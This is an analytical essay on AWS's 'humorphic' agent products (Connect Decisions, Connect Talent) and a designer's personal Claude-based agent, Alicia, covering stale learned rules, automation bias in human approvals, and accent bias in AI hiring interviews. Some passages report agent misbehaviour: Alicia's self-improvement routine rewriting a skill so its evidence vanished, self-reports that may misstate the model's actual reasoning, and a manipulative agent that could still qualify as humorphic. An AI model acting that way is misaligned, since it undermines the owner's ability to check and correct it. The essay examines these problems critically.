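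The trigger for the question is easy to detect, since the planner accepts, changes or rejects recommendations within the program. The reason is harder to get, because the agent asks when the planner has just made a decision and wants to act on it. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, the assistant also stepped in when a developer turned down one of its edits, and developers dismissed 62% of those interventions. The comparison is loose, because that assistant offered an explanation or an alternative rather than asking for a reason. Still, a planner in the middle of a disruption is likely to type two or three words just to dismiss the question. The agent might learn more by asking once the order is on its way.

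In a hypothetical example, a shipment of shoes is running late, and the agent recommends sending the replacement by sea for $4,000. The planner sensibly chooses air freight for $30,000, because the retailer is opening a new store on Friday and its contract includes a $100,000 penalty for late delivery. When the agent asks for the reason, the planner writes "customer can't wait", and the agent stores a preference for speed over cost.

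Three months later, another shipment to the same retailer is late. This time there is no store opening and no penalty, and the retailer has six weeks of stock. The agent recommends air freight because of the earlier decision. If the planner accepts, the company spends an extra $26,000 unnecessarily. Asking again about cost or speed would probably have prevented this, but the agent doesn't ask because it saved the earlier answer.

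The mistake can also spread. Ozgur Dogan, the vice president in charge of AWS Supply Chain, told Supply Chain Dive that when a planner takes an action, "the system learns from it and spreads [it] to everyone". If planners at 20 sites each accept one such recommendation, the waste comes to $520,000. *Adaptive Intelligence*, AWS's product page for this feature, advertises that knowledge persists across planning cycles and stays when people leave, so the mistake may continue after everyone has forgotten the store opening. The page also promises junior planners the confidence of senior ones, but junior planners are the least likely to notice that the reason for a rule no longer holds.

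AWS provides some protection against outdated rules. The *Amazon Connect Decisions FAQs* mentions activity logs that show who changed what and why, and each recommendation comes with an explanation the planner can check. The user guide also advises customers to review their settings regularly. These measures help people who go looking for outdated rules, but the *Adaptive Intelligence* page mentions no expiry date for what the agents learn.

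Other companies treat outdated memories as a normal part of running such software. MicroStrategy's *Forget Learnings* describes a user who teaches an assistant in April that "last month" means March. In May this is wrong, so the user can tell the assistant to forget it. Automation Anywhere lets people approve, reject or delete an agent's memories and see which are still waiting for approval.

SpotMe's users disagreed about whether an assistant should learn from their reactions. One wanted to mark a decision as good or bad and have this affect similar moments later. Another noticed that an earlier negative comment seemed to have influenced a later decision, and had not wanted that. An agent could deal with both cases by also asking whether the reason will apply again. In the shoe example, the planner's answer would have produced a much better rule, which is to pay for air freight when the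 penalty for lateness exceeds the extra cost.

### Amazon Science's separate framework

*Designing AI agents that know when to step back*, published by Amazon Science, takes a different approach to how much an agent should involve people. It proposes that an agent should become more or less noticeable as circumstances change, so the agent need not always act like a teammate. The article does not mention humorphism or the Connect products.

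The framework has three zones of coordination. In "done with me", the person and the AI work closely together, for example on a complicated document. In "done for me", the person sets a task, such as researching competitors, and reviews the result. In "done under me", the AI works unobtrusively in the background, as predictive text does. Only the first is much like working with a colleague. A job may pass through several zones, with the person closely involved in setting the goals, little involved while the agent works, and more involved again at the review.

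Amazon Science also built a prototype with what it calls "responsive salience", where salience means how prominent the AI feels to the user. A monitoring agent keeps assessing how complex the task is, how risky it appears and how comfortable the user seems. For example, if the user is a beginner or the work involves sensitive data, the system gives fuller explanations and asks for approval more often. The user can override the change. When confidence recovers or the task ends, the settings quietly go back to what they were.

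Preferences differed sharply in early tests. One person felt "visually fatigued" by the amount of communication, while another liked getting suggestions for what to ask next. A third wanted some oversight of the agent's plans but found it "too annoying" to approve everything. Several participants did not notice the adjustments until the researchers pointed them out, which Amazon Science takes as a sign that a well-calibrated system can feel seamless. Amazon Science does not say how many people took part.

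It is risky to let a person's comfort determine how closely they supervise an agent. Someone who trusts an agent too much will seem comfortable, so the system will show them less and ask for fewer approvals. The actual risk of the task is a safer guide because it doesn't depend on how relaxed the user is.

### Reviewing work that nobody watched

Ouilhet Olmos objects to approvals in which a person merely presses "accept". Roche describes the humorphic alternative as one in which people stay responsible for judgment and agents handle execution.

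Connect Decisions nevertheless depends on that click. According to AWS's *Configuring Action Settings*, the product cannot act in a customer's business systems by default. Once a customer enables this, the agent acts only after someone accepts the specific recommendation. AWS says the agent then carries out the action, which can include purchase orders, directly in other companies' software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. By these definitions, the planner is in the loop. But Amazon also promised in the launch text that routine exceptions would "start resolving themselves", which sounds more like having a human on the loop.

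Clicking to approve an action is a safeguard only if the person clicking would catch a mistake. People tend to rely too much on automated output, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the software did not flag.

How often people follow bad advice varies a good deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public in an identification task. The rate at which participants gave an answer, saw a contradictory AI recommendation that was wrong, and switched to it was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are fairly low, but the participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A planner, or a recruiter who opens an AI interviewer's scores,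 usually sees the recommendation first and so has no answer of their own to defend.

The evidence is inconclusive on whether time pressure makes reviewers more likely to give in. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, notes that the effect may depend on the task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Humorphism may create both conditions. In Ouilhet Olmos's example, a planner who disagrees has to explain why, while one who agrees presumably just accepts, so disagreeing takes slightly more work. Calling the agent a teammate may also encourage a favourable attitude to AI. AWS could reduce the difference in effort by sometimes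 asking planners to explain why they accepted a recommendation.

The explanations attached to each recommendation don't fully solve the problem either. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easier than solving the problem alone. A planner can quickly check a supplier's new delivery date, but checking a forecast for a product with no sales history is much harder. AWS says that customers have high confidence in the recommendations because they can see the reasoning. That is evidence of trust, but it would be more reassuring with figures on how many bad recommendations customers reject.

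One remedy with experimental support is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Connect Decisions already asks planners to choose between cost and speed, so the agent could describe the disruption, ask that question, and only then give its own view. The planner would have to think about the problem first, which is closer to the role Ouilhet Olmos wants for people than clicking "accept". This would also take more of the planner's time, so it makes most sense for expensive or unusual decisions.

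It would do nothing about errors of omission. Amazon promises that Connect Decisions can replace thousands of alerts with a handful of priorities, and a planner cannot reject a bad decision to leave an alert off the list. A panel like SpotMe's Audit would help. If planners regularly reviewed a random sample of the alerts the agent had set aside, they could find what it was missing and correct the rules.

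## The designer's personal prototype

Ouilhet Olmos has his own AI agent, Alicia, which keeps its memory in files that he can open and correct. He began building it in January 2026 and works on it at weekends. The Creative Factor presents Alicia as his proof of concept for humorphism.

Alicia is a personal project and AWS does not sell it. Ouilhet Olmos (2026), in *Co-Ontogeny by Archetypal Scaffolding*, the technical paper that accompanies his essay *The Humorphic Partnership*, states that he works on it independently of Amazon, which had no role in the study. The agent runs on Claude, the family of AI models made by Anthropic, and anyone may copy the code. Alicia therefore tells us a good deal about what its designer means by humorphism, and very little about how the Connect products work inside. (The paper also says he has been developing humorphism since 2024, but its reference for that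 year is a project website he still updates.)

He started by giving the agent his notes and underlinings from every book he had read. He told The Creative Factor that on a typical morning he sits in the sauna and listens to an audio conversation between Alicia and an imagined 100-year-old version of himself. After a cold plunge, he calls the agent and talks without interruption. While he is on his way to work, it sends him a message that may tell him where his thinking seems confused, and in the evening it asks what surprised him that day.

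### Files, archetypes and loops

Alicia's memory is a folder of plain text files, which Ouilhet Olmos calls the vault. He and the agent both write in it, and it holds his notes, the agent's descriptions of itself, logs of what it has done, and a "constitution" of ten principles. When he wants the agent to behave differently, he adds a sentence to the constitution, and the agent incorporates it the following week. He says the agent has objected in writing several times, and that some changes were dropped as a result.

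He also says there is "no hidden state", which goes too far, because the replies come from Claude and he cannot read that model's inner workings. According to My Alicia's *Documentation*, the guide to the public version, each conversation and its relevant context go to Anthropic's servers for processing. The files do influence the agent, because it reads them before it writes. But when an agent explains its own behaviour in a file, that explanation is also generated text and may be wrong.

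The six "archetypes" are modes of response named after figures from myth, religion and literature. Beatrice, Dante's guide in Paradise, describes how Ouilhet Olmos is changing. The Muse brings up an old note when it seems relevant. The Daimon, named after the inner voice Socrates reported hearing, warns him about patterns he has missed. Ariadne helps him stay oriented in a complicated subject, Psyche stays with painful material, and Musubi, a Shinto idea of a creative binding force, attends to the bond between him and the assistant. He also named a seventh archetype to avoid, the Sylph, an endlessly agreeable assistant with charm but no substance.

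The agent runs three loops at different speeds. "Listen" handles the current conversation, "Notice" looks for patterns over minutes or hours, and "Know" reflects over days or weeks. The slower loops read the faster ones' logs. The agent also checks itself at three levels. It scores its own replies against the constitution, a routine called "improve" periodically rewrites the instructions for its skills, and a weekly report evaluates whether the rewriting helps. A separate weekly review of AI research proposes changes to the code or the constitution.

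The public version that people can install is simpler. Users choose one archetype, and live conversation runs on a smaller Claude model than the one in the paper. My Alicia puts the cost for a steady user at $10 to $20 a month.

### The weekly document about the partnership

Early every Sunday the agent writes a profile of itself, a profile of Ouilhet Olmos, and a third document, called the delta, which assesses how their relationship is going. He considers the delta the most important file in the system. According to one from early May, Alicia was good at turning his philosophical insights into usable claims but "misses his embodiment needs", meaning his body and physical life. He says he had not noticed this.

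The essay describes the delta as "neither hers nor mine" and credits the partnership with writing it. But according to the technical paper, the agent writes all of it, and Ouilhet Olmos reads it without editing. The agent therefore writes all three documents, and the delta is closer to one colleague's notes on a working relationship than to a joint statement, though such notes can still be perceptive.

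They can also overinterpret weak evidence. The same delta described a "dramatic pivot" in his thinking because the number of notes synthesising his ideas had risen by 535% in a week, from 17 to 108. But the paper also reports 257 of these notes two weeks before the supposed pivot and 14 the week after it. The count varies too much from week to week for one rise to mean a change of intellectual direction.

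### Six conditions for a "humorphic partnership"

In the essay of 19 May 2026, Ouilhet Olmos calls a partnership humorphic if it meets six conditions. Most of the failing examples below come from the paper. He names no product for the second condition, so its example is the usual design he complains about.

| Condition | In plain words | A system that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent self-models on both sides | The person and the agent each keep a lasting written account of themselves | A companion chatbot such as Replika, which keeps no self-portrait the user can read |
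| Externalised memory | Both read and write the same stored record | An assistant that keeps its memory in hidden prompts or numerical codes |
| Recursive mutual modelling | Each keeps a picture of the other, and the pictures affect how each sees itself | An AI attached to a shared document, such as Notion AI |
| Temporal continuity | The record lasts long enough for old entries to inform new ones | Two chatbots that talk in a simulation and start afresh each time |
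| Partnership-level representation | A separate document describes the relationship | ChatGPT with its memory switched on, which stores facts about the user only |
| Reflexive modification | The system can revise these accounts from what it learns, without waiting for instructions | A notebook that two people share, since it involves no agent |

The last example is a problem because the essay and the paper, which he published together, contradict each other on whether a humorphic partnership requires an AI. The essay says that two people who keep journals about each other and their relationship have a humorphic partnership, and that people have had such partnerships for centuries. The paper rules out two people with a shared notebook because neither of them is an AI.

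The essay's chapters do not match its list either. They present the archetypes as the second condition and the three levels of self-checking as the fourth, but the final definition replaces these with the two self-models and the mutual modelling. The change is probably an improvement, because almost no one would meet a definition that required Beatrice, but it leaves the archetypes as a feature of one man's system.

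A bigger limitation is that the six conditions cover only what the system records and revises, not whether the user benefits. A manipulative agent would qualify if it kept a candid-looking diary, profiled its user and wrote a weekly report on the relationship.

### What the logs can and cannot show

Alicia's log records which archetype produced each of its deeper interactions. Beatrice produced 51% of them and the Muse 34%. Ouilhet Olmos concludes from the combined 85% that the partnership works as "growth-witnessing, not assistance".

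The log could hardly have shown anything else, because none of the six archetypes stands for getting a job done. An interaction in which Alicia helped with a task would either get a mythological label or go uncounted. My Alicia describes software that does such tasks, including summarising an inbox, drafting replies and making PDFs. The 85% figure shows which of six reflective modes the program selected most often.

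Several of the essay's dates and figures don't fit together:

- The essay says the archetype figures cover the "four months" since logging began. According to the paper, logging began on 18 April, one month before the essay came out.
- Ouilhet Olmos dates the day Alicia "received her inner life" to 12 April and describes the results "four months later". The essay appeared 37 days later.
- After Beatrice and the Muse, the essay refers to the "remaining three" archetypes. Four remain, and Ariadne seems to be the one he forgot.
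- The essay recalls a weekly self-portrait from a Sunday in late April. The paper lists only three of these portraits, the first dated 4 May. He may be remembering one of the weekly profiles, which started earlier.

The essay gives Beatrice's share as 51% in one place and 42% in another, but these figures don't conflict because the lower one comes from a single week's delta. The paper also counts 181 logged events in some places and more than 190 in others, but the difference is too small to affect the overall findings.

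These slips matter mostly because they make a month of measurements look much longer. The essay's account of fixing a problem in the partnership is harder to excuse. The early May delta warned that Beatrice was crowding out Psyche and the Daimon, the two archetypes meant for painful material and for warnings. Ouilhet Olmos writes, "We corrected," but the paper reports that neither archetype appeared from 4 May to the end of the log on 18 May.

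The paper also measures how evenly the agent used its archetypes, with a quantity called Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is each archetype's share of the week's events. If the agent used all six equally, H would be about 2.58 bits. It was 2.07 in the week of 20 April and fell every week to 0.95 in the week of 11 May. That is like going from an even spread over four archetypes to one over fewer than two, and most of the fall came after the warning was recorded or shortly before. The agent's habits became narrower, but he may mean that he corrected his own habits and rested more, which the log would not record.

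The paper describes this narrowing as a healthy "consolidation" in its section on results, but as the strongest single failure in the data in its section on failures. The entropy figure can't show which interpretation is right, because it measures how much variety there was and not whether that variety was useful.

### The self-improvement reports

The weekly reports on the "improve" routine put its effectiveness at 50% on 19 April and 36.4% on 26 April, then at zero for three weeks in a row. Ouilhet Olmos considers these reports among the most consequential things Alicia has produced. Alicia reported the decline in writing, whereas he thinks a companion app built to keep people engaged would have hidden it behind extra warmth.

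But the zeros may not reflect a decline. Ouilhet Olmos reports that the agent checked the results of its rewriting 41 times between the week of 20 April and the week of 18 May, and that every check returned "insufficient data". A score of 0.0% therefore does not show whether the rewriting failed or there was too little data to judge it. The 36.4% is also odd, because no check that week had enough data, and he gives no formula for effectiveness that would explain it.

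The routine itself caused some of the missing data. In one run it rewrote a skill so drastically that the count of recorded episodes for that skill dropped from 71 to 0, which removed the evidence needed to judge the rewrite. The agent's report identified this problem correctly. This is the best example in favor of readable self-reports, because an owner who opened the file would have known what to repair.

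Ouilhet Olmos argues that any company could add such a report within a week, and he is right that it takes little effort. A scheduled job prompts the model for a diagnosis and saves the answer where the owner will see it, so the report doesn't depend on the model being especially honest. It does depend on someone acting on the answer, and in this case the score stayed at zero for three weeks. The Creative Factor's profile gives a much more positive account, in which Alicia rewrites its code every weekend and "by Monday morning, she's new". None of the 41 checks showed that Alicia was better.

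### The failures he admits

Ouilhet Olmos is unusually open about what went wrong. The agent encouraged his philosophising for weeks while he neglected rest, parenting and his physical limits. One Sunday he closed a portrait of himself almost as soon as he opened it, because it described something he wasn't ready to have seen, and he stayed away from it for two days. The agent's replies also broke off mid-sentence, particularly when it was trying to capture an emotional moment. New rules made this rarer but did not stop it.

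His most serious worry, in early May, was that he might be living out a story the system had supplied. Alicia would describe how he was changing, and he would pick up the description's vocabulary in his own notes. The next portrait then cited those words as further proof of the change. He writes that it "does not feel like dependence" but "feels like clarity."

The paper's best example of mutual influence has the same structure. On 26 April the designer recorded a voice note about a new "dynamic grammar" for describing the world through relationships. Ten hours later the agent wrote that this grammar "belongs to both of us", and two days after that he spoke of the grammar "we're seeking". The paper presents this as proof that an idea passed from him to the agent and back in altered form. One "we" is weak evidence for that, and if he did borrow the phrasing, it is equally good evidence for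 the loop that worried him.

The paper lists this kind of self-reinforcing worldview as a risk that its data do not clearly show, although the essay describes him experiencing something very similar. He could read the files, but they did not show whether a phrase was borrowed or independent. He could learn more by having the agent withhold its portraits in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether his vocabulary still changed in the same direction.

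### One user, who is also the builder

Ouilhet Olmos wrote Alicia's software, chose its categories, lived with it, selected the episodes to report and wrote the paper. He acknowledges this and calls the result an existence proof. It does show that one person can build an agent with a readable memory and run it for months.

His larger claim is that the partnership made him "more human", by which he means more present, more reflective and less fragmented. The only evidence is his own account. He took no measurements beforehand, and he spends his mornings reflecting on his life in a sauna, which might make him feel more present without any software. The benefit is the essay's central claim, but the paper treats it as a hypothesis for a preregistered study with several participants, meaning one whose predictions he has filed in advance.

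He also specifies results that would count against him. If someone who has not seen a delta can work out its conclusions from the two individual profiles, then the delta adds nothing and the idea of a partnership-level document fails. This is a good test, and he could run it now without new participants, using the five weeks of profiles and deltas he already has.

### Which conditions Connect meets

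Roche's July interview with Ouilhet Olmos about humorphism and Connect mentions neither Alicia nor the six conditions. Judged by those conditions, Connect Decisions does best on continuity, because what it learns carries over between planning cycles. It at least partly meets the condition on shared memory, since planners add notes and rules that the agents use, but AWS does not say whether planners can open and edit everything the agents have learned.

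The product partly meets two more conditions. The agents build up a picture of a team's priorities, but there is no sign that this changes any picture they have of themselves. AWS's *Amazon Connect Decisions Documentation* also describes them as learning from how plans turn out, so they can change without an instruction, but only in what they recommend. The documentation more cautiously says the agents are "designed to" learn, while the product page says they do. Neither mentions a self-description written by the agent or a document about its relationship with the planners.

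Connect Talent is further from the prototype. AWS says recruiters can edit its questions before an interview goes live, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they also adjust the score thresholds as they see how new hires perform, so people make these revisions. The product keeps audit logs, which help with accountability, but AWS does not mention a self-model or an account of the working relationship in its descriptions of the product.

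Connect can still count as a humorphic product, because Ouilhet Olmos treats the partnership as one form that humorphism can take. Few supply planners would want a weekly essay about their relationship with the software, but he expects the readable memory to suit office assistants too. In the example of the late shoes, a planner could have opened the memory file, found the stored preference for speed, and added that it applied only because of the penalty.

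An office version would need different rules about who may read its files. Alicia's files record that its owner once opened an uncomfortable description of himself and closed it again, and he may learn something from that. In a company's system, a manager could read the same kind of entry about an employee.

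## How Connect Talent interviews and scores applicants

Connect Talent, which interviews applicants by voice, applies humorphism to high-volume hiring. GeekWire reported that AWS built it for industries such as manufacturing, logistics, retail and hospitality rather than for corporate recruiting. According to TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent*, McDonald's and Starbucks already use hiring bots from other suppliers, and the HR analyst Josh Bersin wondered whether such a crowded market was worth Amazon's time.

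### From job description to morning brief

Suppose a chain of shoe shops needs 50 temporary sales assistants for December. A recruiter gives Connect Talent the job description, and the agent works out which competencies the job requires, writes questions to test them and sets criteria for scoring the answers. The recruiter can change the competencies and questions, and Amazon says the system contacts no applicants until the recruiter approves the plan. The chain can also supply its own hiring principles, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*.

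This approval is the time to catch mistakes, because every applicant will face the same plan. If the agent lists "fluent communication" as a competency for a stockroom job, the recruiter can delete it.

Applicants then receive an invitation and choose a time, day or night. They need only a phone with an internet connection. They take a skills assessment, which covers things like problem-solving and approach to work, and an interview, which usually lasts 10 to 20 minutes. *在数十亿个Agent运行之前，亚马逊先让Agent学会了管库存和招人* (李, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews, describes an AWS demonstration in Beijing in which the assessment came first. The preview is free and supports six languages (English, Portuguese, French, Italian, German and Spanish). AWS's terms still labelled the product a preview on 28 May 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such documents.

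AWS calls the conversation a structured interview, meaning that every applicant gets the same job-related questions and is scored on the same criteria. But the interviews are not fully uniform, because the agent also asks follow-up questions based on each applicant's answers. These help people who give a short first answer because they are nervous, but they also mean that two applicants may get different chances to add the detail that earns a higher score.

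AWS says the system can evaluate hundreds of applicants at once. By morning, the recruiter has a brief with competency scores, full transcripts and notes, and can open the recordings. TechTarget's screenshot shows the results in a chat interface. The scores can also go back into the employer's applicant tracking system.

The overnight brief is the clearest example of humorphism in the product, since it resembles the work of a junior colleague who holds the first interviews and leaves notes on the recruiter's desk. The interview plan is somewhat similar, because the agent drafts it and a person corrects it. The other humorphic habits are harder to find. Connect Decisions asks planners for their reasons and remembers the answers, but Amazon describes nothing similar for a recruiter who turns down a high-scoring applicant. This may be for the best, because a recruiter's unexamined preferences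 could otherwise affect the scores of all later applicants.

### What a scored answer might contain

An image Amazon published at the launch shows the AI interviewer asking an applicant to describe a time they went above and beyond for a customer. Suppose an applicant to the shoe chain describes a woman who came in just before closing and needed black shoes for a funeral the next morning. The shop had none in her size, so the applicant called the other branches, found a pair and drove over to fetch them after work. The interviewer asks whether anyone else knew about this, and the applicant says the manager had agreed to it.

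The scores for that answer might look like this. The competencies, the scale and the reasons are all invented for illustration:

| Competency | Score out of 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer focus | 5 | Recognised that the customer had a deadline and met it |
| Problem-solving | 4 | Tried other branches instead of turning the customer away |
| Judgment | 3 | Had the manager's agreement but mentioned it only when asked |

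In *Amazon Connect Talent*, AWS promises reasoning with every score, "nothing hidden, everything explainable". A recruiter could compare each reason with the transcript and might well decide that the 3 is harsh, because the original question didn't mention a manager. But as with Alicia's files, the stated reason may not be how the model arrived at the score.

Even an accurate explanation wouldn't reveal that the question can favor applicants with more freedom outside work. This applicant had a car and a free evening, while someone who has to collect a child at six may be just as good with customers but have a less impressive story. The recruiter could reduce this advantage at the approval stage by asking instead about a problem the applicant solved during a normal shift.

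### Who makes the decision

Press accounts of Connect Talent seem to contradict Amazon's statement that "the recruiter makes the call". Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* that Connect Talent conducts voice interviews "with no human in the loop", and Bensinger reported that it can interview people and prepare notes "all without human intervention".

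A person approves the plan before the interview and decides afterwards whom to hire, but no person takes part in the interview or the scoring.

The contract supports Amazon's version. In its service terms, AWS (2026) states that Connect Talent is "not intended to serve as the sole basis for employment decisions". The employer must review all output before using it in a decision, and must handle corrections, appeals and any legally required explanations. TechRepublic's *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Into AI Tools for Hiring* (2026) called the human in the loop "both a product philosophy and a liability hedge". The hedge is clear in the terms, which leave the employer to answer for a bad decision.

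So a recruiter chooses the people who get jobs. It is less clear who turns down the rest.

### Applicants whom no recruiter reads about

If 1,000 people apply to the shoe chain and each interview lasts 15 minutes, the agents produce 250 hours of recordings overnight. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each transcript and its scores would need about 83 hours, or more than two working weeks. Most recruiters would start with the highest scores and stop when they had found 50 good people. If that took 120 files, the other 880 applicants would be rejected based on scores that nobody had checked.

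AWS doesn't describe Connect Talent as rejecting anyone automatically. But SiliconANGLE's Zeus Kerravala writes that recruiters begin with "a curated pipeline" and can adjust score thresholds, so applicants below the threshold are effectively rejected if nobody opens their files. This also conflicts with a literal reading of the contract. Skipping a file because of its low score uses that score in an employment decision, so the recruiter should have reviewed the file first. An employer that reviewed every low-scoring file would lose much of the time the product saves.

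Amazon points out that recruiters often start the week with more applications than they can work through, so many applicants go unread without AI. The best argument for the product from the applicant's side is that an interview gives someone with a thin résumé a chance to impress. Whether the product makes hiring fairer or better depends on whether its scores identify good workers more reliably than a quick skim of résumés does. AWS describes the assessments as "science-backed" and "designed to predict candidate success", but its product pages give no figures for how accurate the predictions are.

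Employers can't easily find out for themselves either, because they only see how well the people they hire perform. If the system underrates a group of applicants, few of them get jobs, and the employer never learns how well the rest would have done.

The recruiter could read a random sample of 50 of the 880 unopened interviews, which would take about four hours. The scores would need to be hidden, because people tend to defer to automated advice. If five of the 50 applicants were good enough to shortlist, about 90 of the 880 would probably be suitable.

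### Whose teammate the agent is

The agent works for the recruiter and assesses the applicant. Human interviewers do too, and applicants know it, but a human interviewer sometimes helps an applicant, for example by mentioning a more suitable vacancy at another branch or by arguing their case to a doubtful manager. Amazon mostly offers applicants convenience, such as an interview at 9 p.m. after the children are in bed. The agent acts as a colleague to the recruiter, not the applicant, by doing preparatory work and explaining its reasoning.

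AWS's terms allow it to use interview content to develop and improve Connect Talent unless the employer opts out. An applicant who objects must rely on the employer to opt out or offer another way to apply. The employer is also responsible for telling applicants how the system uses their data and for getting any consent the law requires.

The agent could show applicants the transcript before scoring it and let them correct any errors, since they know best what they said. This would help recruiters as well.

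### What the anonymous dashboard leaves in

Amazon says Connect Talent promotes objectivity by focusing on "skills and competencies, not demographics". The tool removes names and other identifying information from the recruiter's dashboard and shows scores instead of résumés. This is a sensible precaution because recruiters can't react to names they don't see. DeMaio went further and told TechTarget that the AI is "less judgmental" than people.

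The anonymity has gaps, however. Kerravala says the dashboard eliminates accent as a source of bias, but recruiters can open the interview recordings and often tell an applicant's sex, rough age and background from the voice. Applicants may also reveal personal details in what they say, by mentioning a husband or a mosque, and AWS does not say whether it edits such details out of the transcripts. Employers also normally keep names alongside applications in their applicant tracking system. To close these gaps, an employer could lock the recordings and names until the recruiter has drawn up a shortlist.

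A bigger limitation is that the dashboard hides information only from the recruiter. The system has already processed the applicant's voice by the time the recruiter sees an anonymous score.

### How an accent could affect a score

Accents can cause trouble before any scoring begins, when the system converts speech into text. In the documentation for Amazon Transcribe, its speech-to-text service, AWS gives the example of "This system can really recognize speech" turning into "This system can wreck a nice beach". The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

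Word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. The shortest way to get from the first sentence to the second is to replace three words and add one. The speaker said six words, so the error rate is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%.

The measure gives every word the same weight, so a low error rate can hide a serious mistake. The applicant in the shoe example "rang round the other branches". If the system transcribes "rang" as "ran", that is one error in an answer of perhaps 60 words, or less than 2%. But the transcript then describes someone who left the shop and ran around town, which looks like poor judgment. A good language model might guess the right word from the context, but an applicant shouldn't lose a job if it doesn't.

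Recent research suggests that these errors matter and don't affect everyone equally. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that people rated speakers lower when the subtitles contained errors. The penalty was the same for American and Indian accents, although the researchers had expected errors to do more harm to speakers with non-standard accents. To isolate the effect of accent, they laid an AI-generated American voice over a talk recorded in an Indian accent, so that viewers saw the same person give the same talk.

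Even if each transcription mistake lowers every applicant's rating by the same amount, applicants with more mistakes in their transcripts end up with lower ratings overall. The paper cites earlier work in which speech recognition for video interviews made more mistakes with non-standard accents. The raters in the experiment were people, however, and an AI scorer might penalize a garbled sentence more or less than they did.

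A small loss of points can have a large effect when an employer uses a threshold. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the recruiter reads only files that score 80 or more. About 16% of applicants get through. Now suppose transcription errors take three points off every applicant in one group, which would be hard to notice in any single file. Only about 10% of that group get through, so the errors exclude nearly four in ten of the people who should have passed.

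AWS has not said whether Connect Talent scores the transcript, the audio or both. In its FAQs, AWS says only that the agents "analyze responses". If the audio is scored, an accent or a hesitation could affect the result even when the system transcribes every word correctly.

Amazon knows about the problem. AWS lists accents, dialects and the speaker's age among the variations that Transcribe has to handle. Amazon included a test with Indian, British and Australian English in its technical report on Nova Sonic, and when it launched the model, it called measuring accuracy across dialects and accents "critical". AWS says the next version, Nova 2 Sonic, is more robust with different accents. But AWS's descriptions of Connect Talent don't name the speech model it uses, and even if they did, a general test of speech recognition can't show how a hiring product scores people. To check that, an employer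 would need the error rate and average score for each group of applicants in Connect Talent itself.

*Lost in Transcription* also notes that people with non-standard accents tend to get lower evaluations at work even when they perform as well as others. Connect Talent could therefore make some mistakes with accents and still treat these applicants more fairly than a human interviewer would. The employer would have to compare the two to find out whether it does.

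*Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) argues for removing markers of speech and accent from hiring altogether and building flexible accommodations into structured interviews. By that standard, a compulsory voice interview is a step backwards. Someone who stammers might do a warehouse job very well but would have to talk to a machine to get it. People with accents may also feel they have to hide them, which one applicant in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) described as stressful in itself. AWS could offer the same questions in writing, with the same scoring criteria, for any job that doesn't depend on speech.

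DeMaio's claims about bias are more careful than some of the marketing. "You can never provably remove 100% of bias," he told Kerravala, and he called fair hiring a "shared responsibility" in which AWS supplies guardrails and shows customers where bias might be entering. He is right that no test can rule out every kind of bias, but tests can detect particular kinds, such as a gap in scores between native and non-native speakers, and their limits are no reason to withhold the results.

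The contract gives the employer most of this shared responsibility. The employer must monitor the output for signs of discrimination, correct any it finds and keep records of any audits the law requires, whatever AWS does itself. The monitoring clause was still in the terms of 2 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Connect Talent bias monitoring obligation*. Anonymous scores make monitoring harder, because an employer can't tell whether older applicants score lower without knowing which applicants are older. The employer would have to collect applicants' ages separately, keep them from recruiters and match them to the scores afterwards.

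### Hiring in "a day"

DeMaio told Kerravala that Connect Talent can cut hiring from "a week or weeks" to "a day", with a "5x, 10x improvement" in the time it takes to make an offer for many high-volume roles. These are the same claim, since cutting five working days to one is a fivefold improvement and cutting ten to one is tenfold. Amazon's other figures vary. It promised to take hiring "from weeks to days" in the launch text, mentions both hours and days in the FAQs, and by November advertised "from weeks to hours" in AWS's *Amazon Connect*.

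AWS has not published data to support any of these figures, such as how long a particular employer took to hire before and after adopting the product. It named no Connect Talent customer at the launch, and the customer videos promoted in the August issue of AWS's *Amazon Connect Family Monthly Newsletter* (2026) were all about Connect Customer. Under the terms, employers' observations about how a preview product performs are AWS's confidential information, so employers in the preview are not free to publish their results.

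The claim is still plausible for the interviews themselves. The shoe chain's 250 hours of interviews would take one human interviewer more than six weeks, even with no time lost to scheduling. Agents could finish them in an evening if all the applicants were available. But the chain would still need about ten recruiters to do the 83 hours of reading in a day. One recruiter could finish in that time only by leaving most of the files unopened, so the promise of speed conflicts with the promise that a person reviews the results.

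A fast offer doesn't necessarily mean a fast start. AWS lists background checks among the tasks that slow recruiters down, but the preview covers only candidate selection. An employer trying out Connect Talent would learn more by measuring the time from application to first day at work and how many new hires remain after three months. Amazon blames poor job fit for early departures, and an employer that has to replace half its staff within months saves very little by hiring quickly.

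## Sounding human while disclosing that it is a machine

Before Connect Talent launched, Colleen Aubrey told Reuters that applicants would know an AI was screening them, Bensinger reported, and that there was "some art around making that voice interaction natural and human". These statements are compatible, because applicants can know the interviewer is a machine and still find it easier to talk to if it sounds natural.

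The two aims conflict more as the interview goes on. The announcement takes about five seconds, and the applicant then talks with the voice for up to 20 minutes. Someone can remember that the interviewer is a program and still feel that it is being kind to them. A "natural" voice can mean one that is easy to talk to or one that is hard to tell from a person's. Applicants benefit from a voice that is easy to talk to, but a humanlike voice works against the announcement, because one that convinced them completely would make them forget it.

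### What makes a voice agent sound natural

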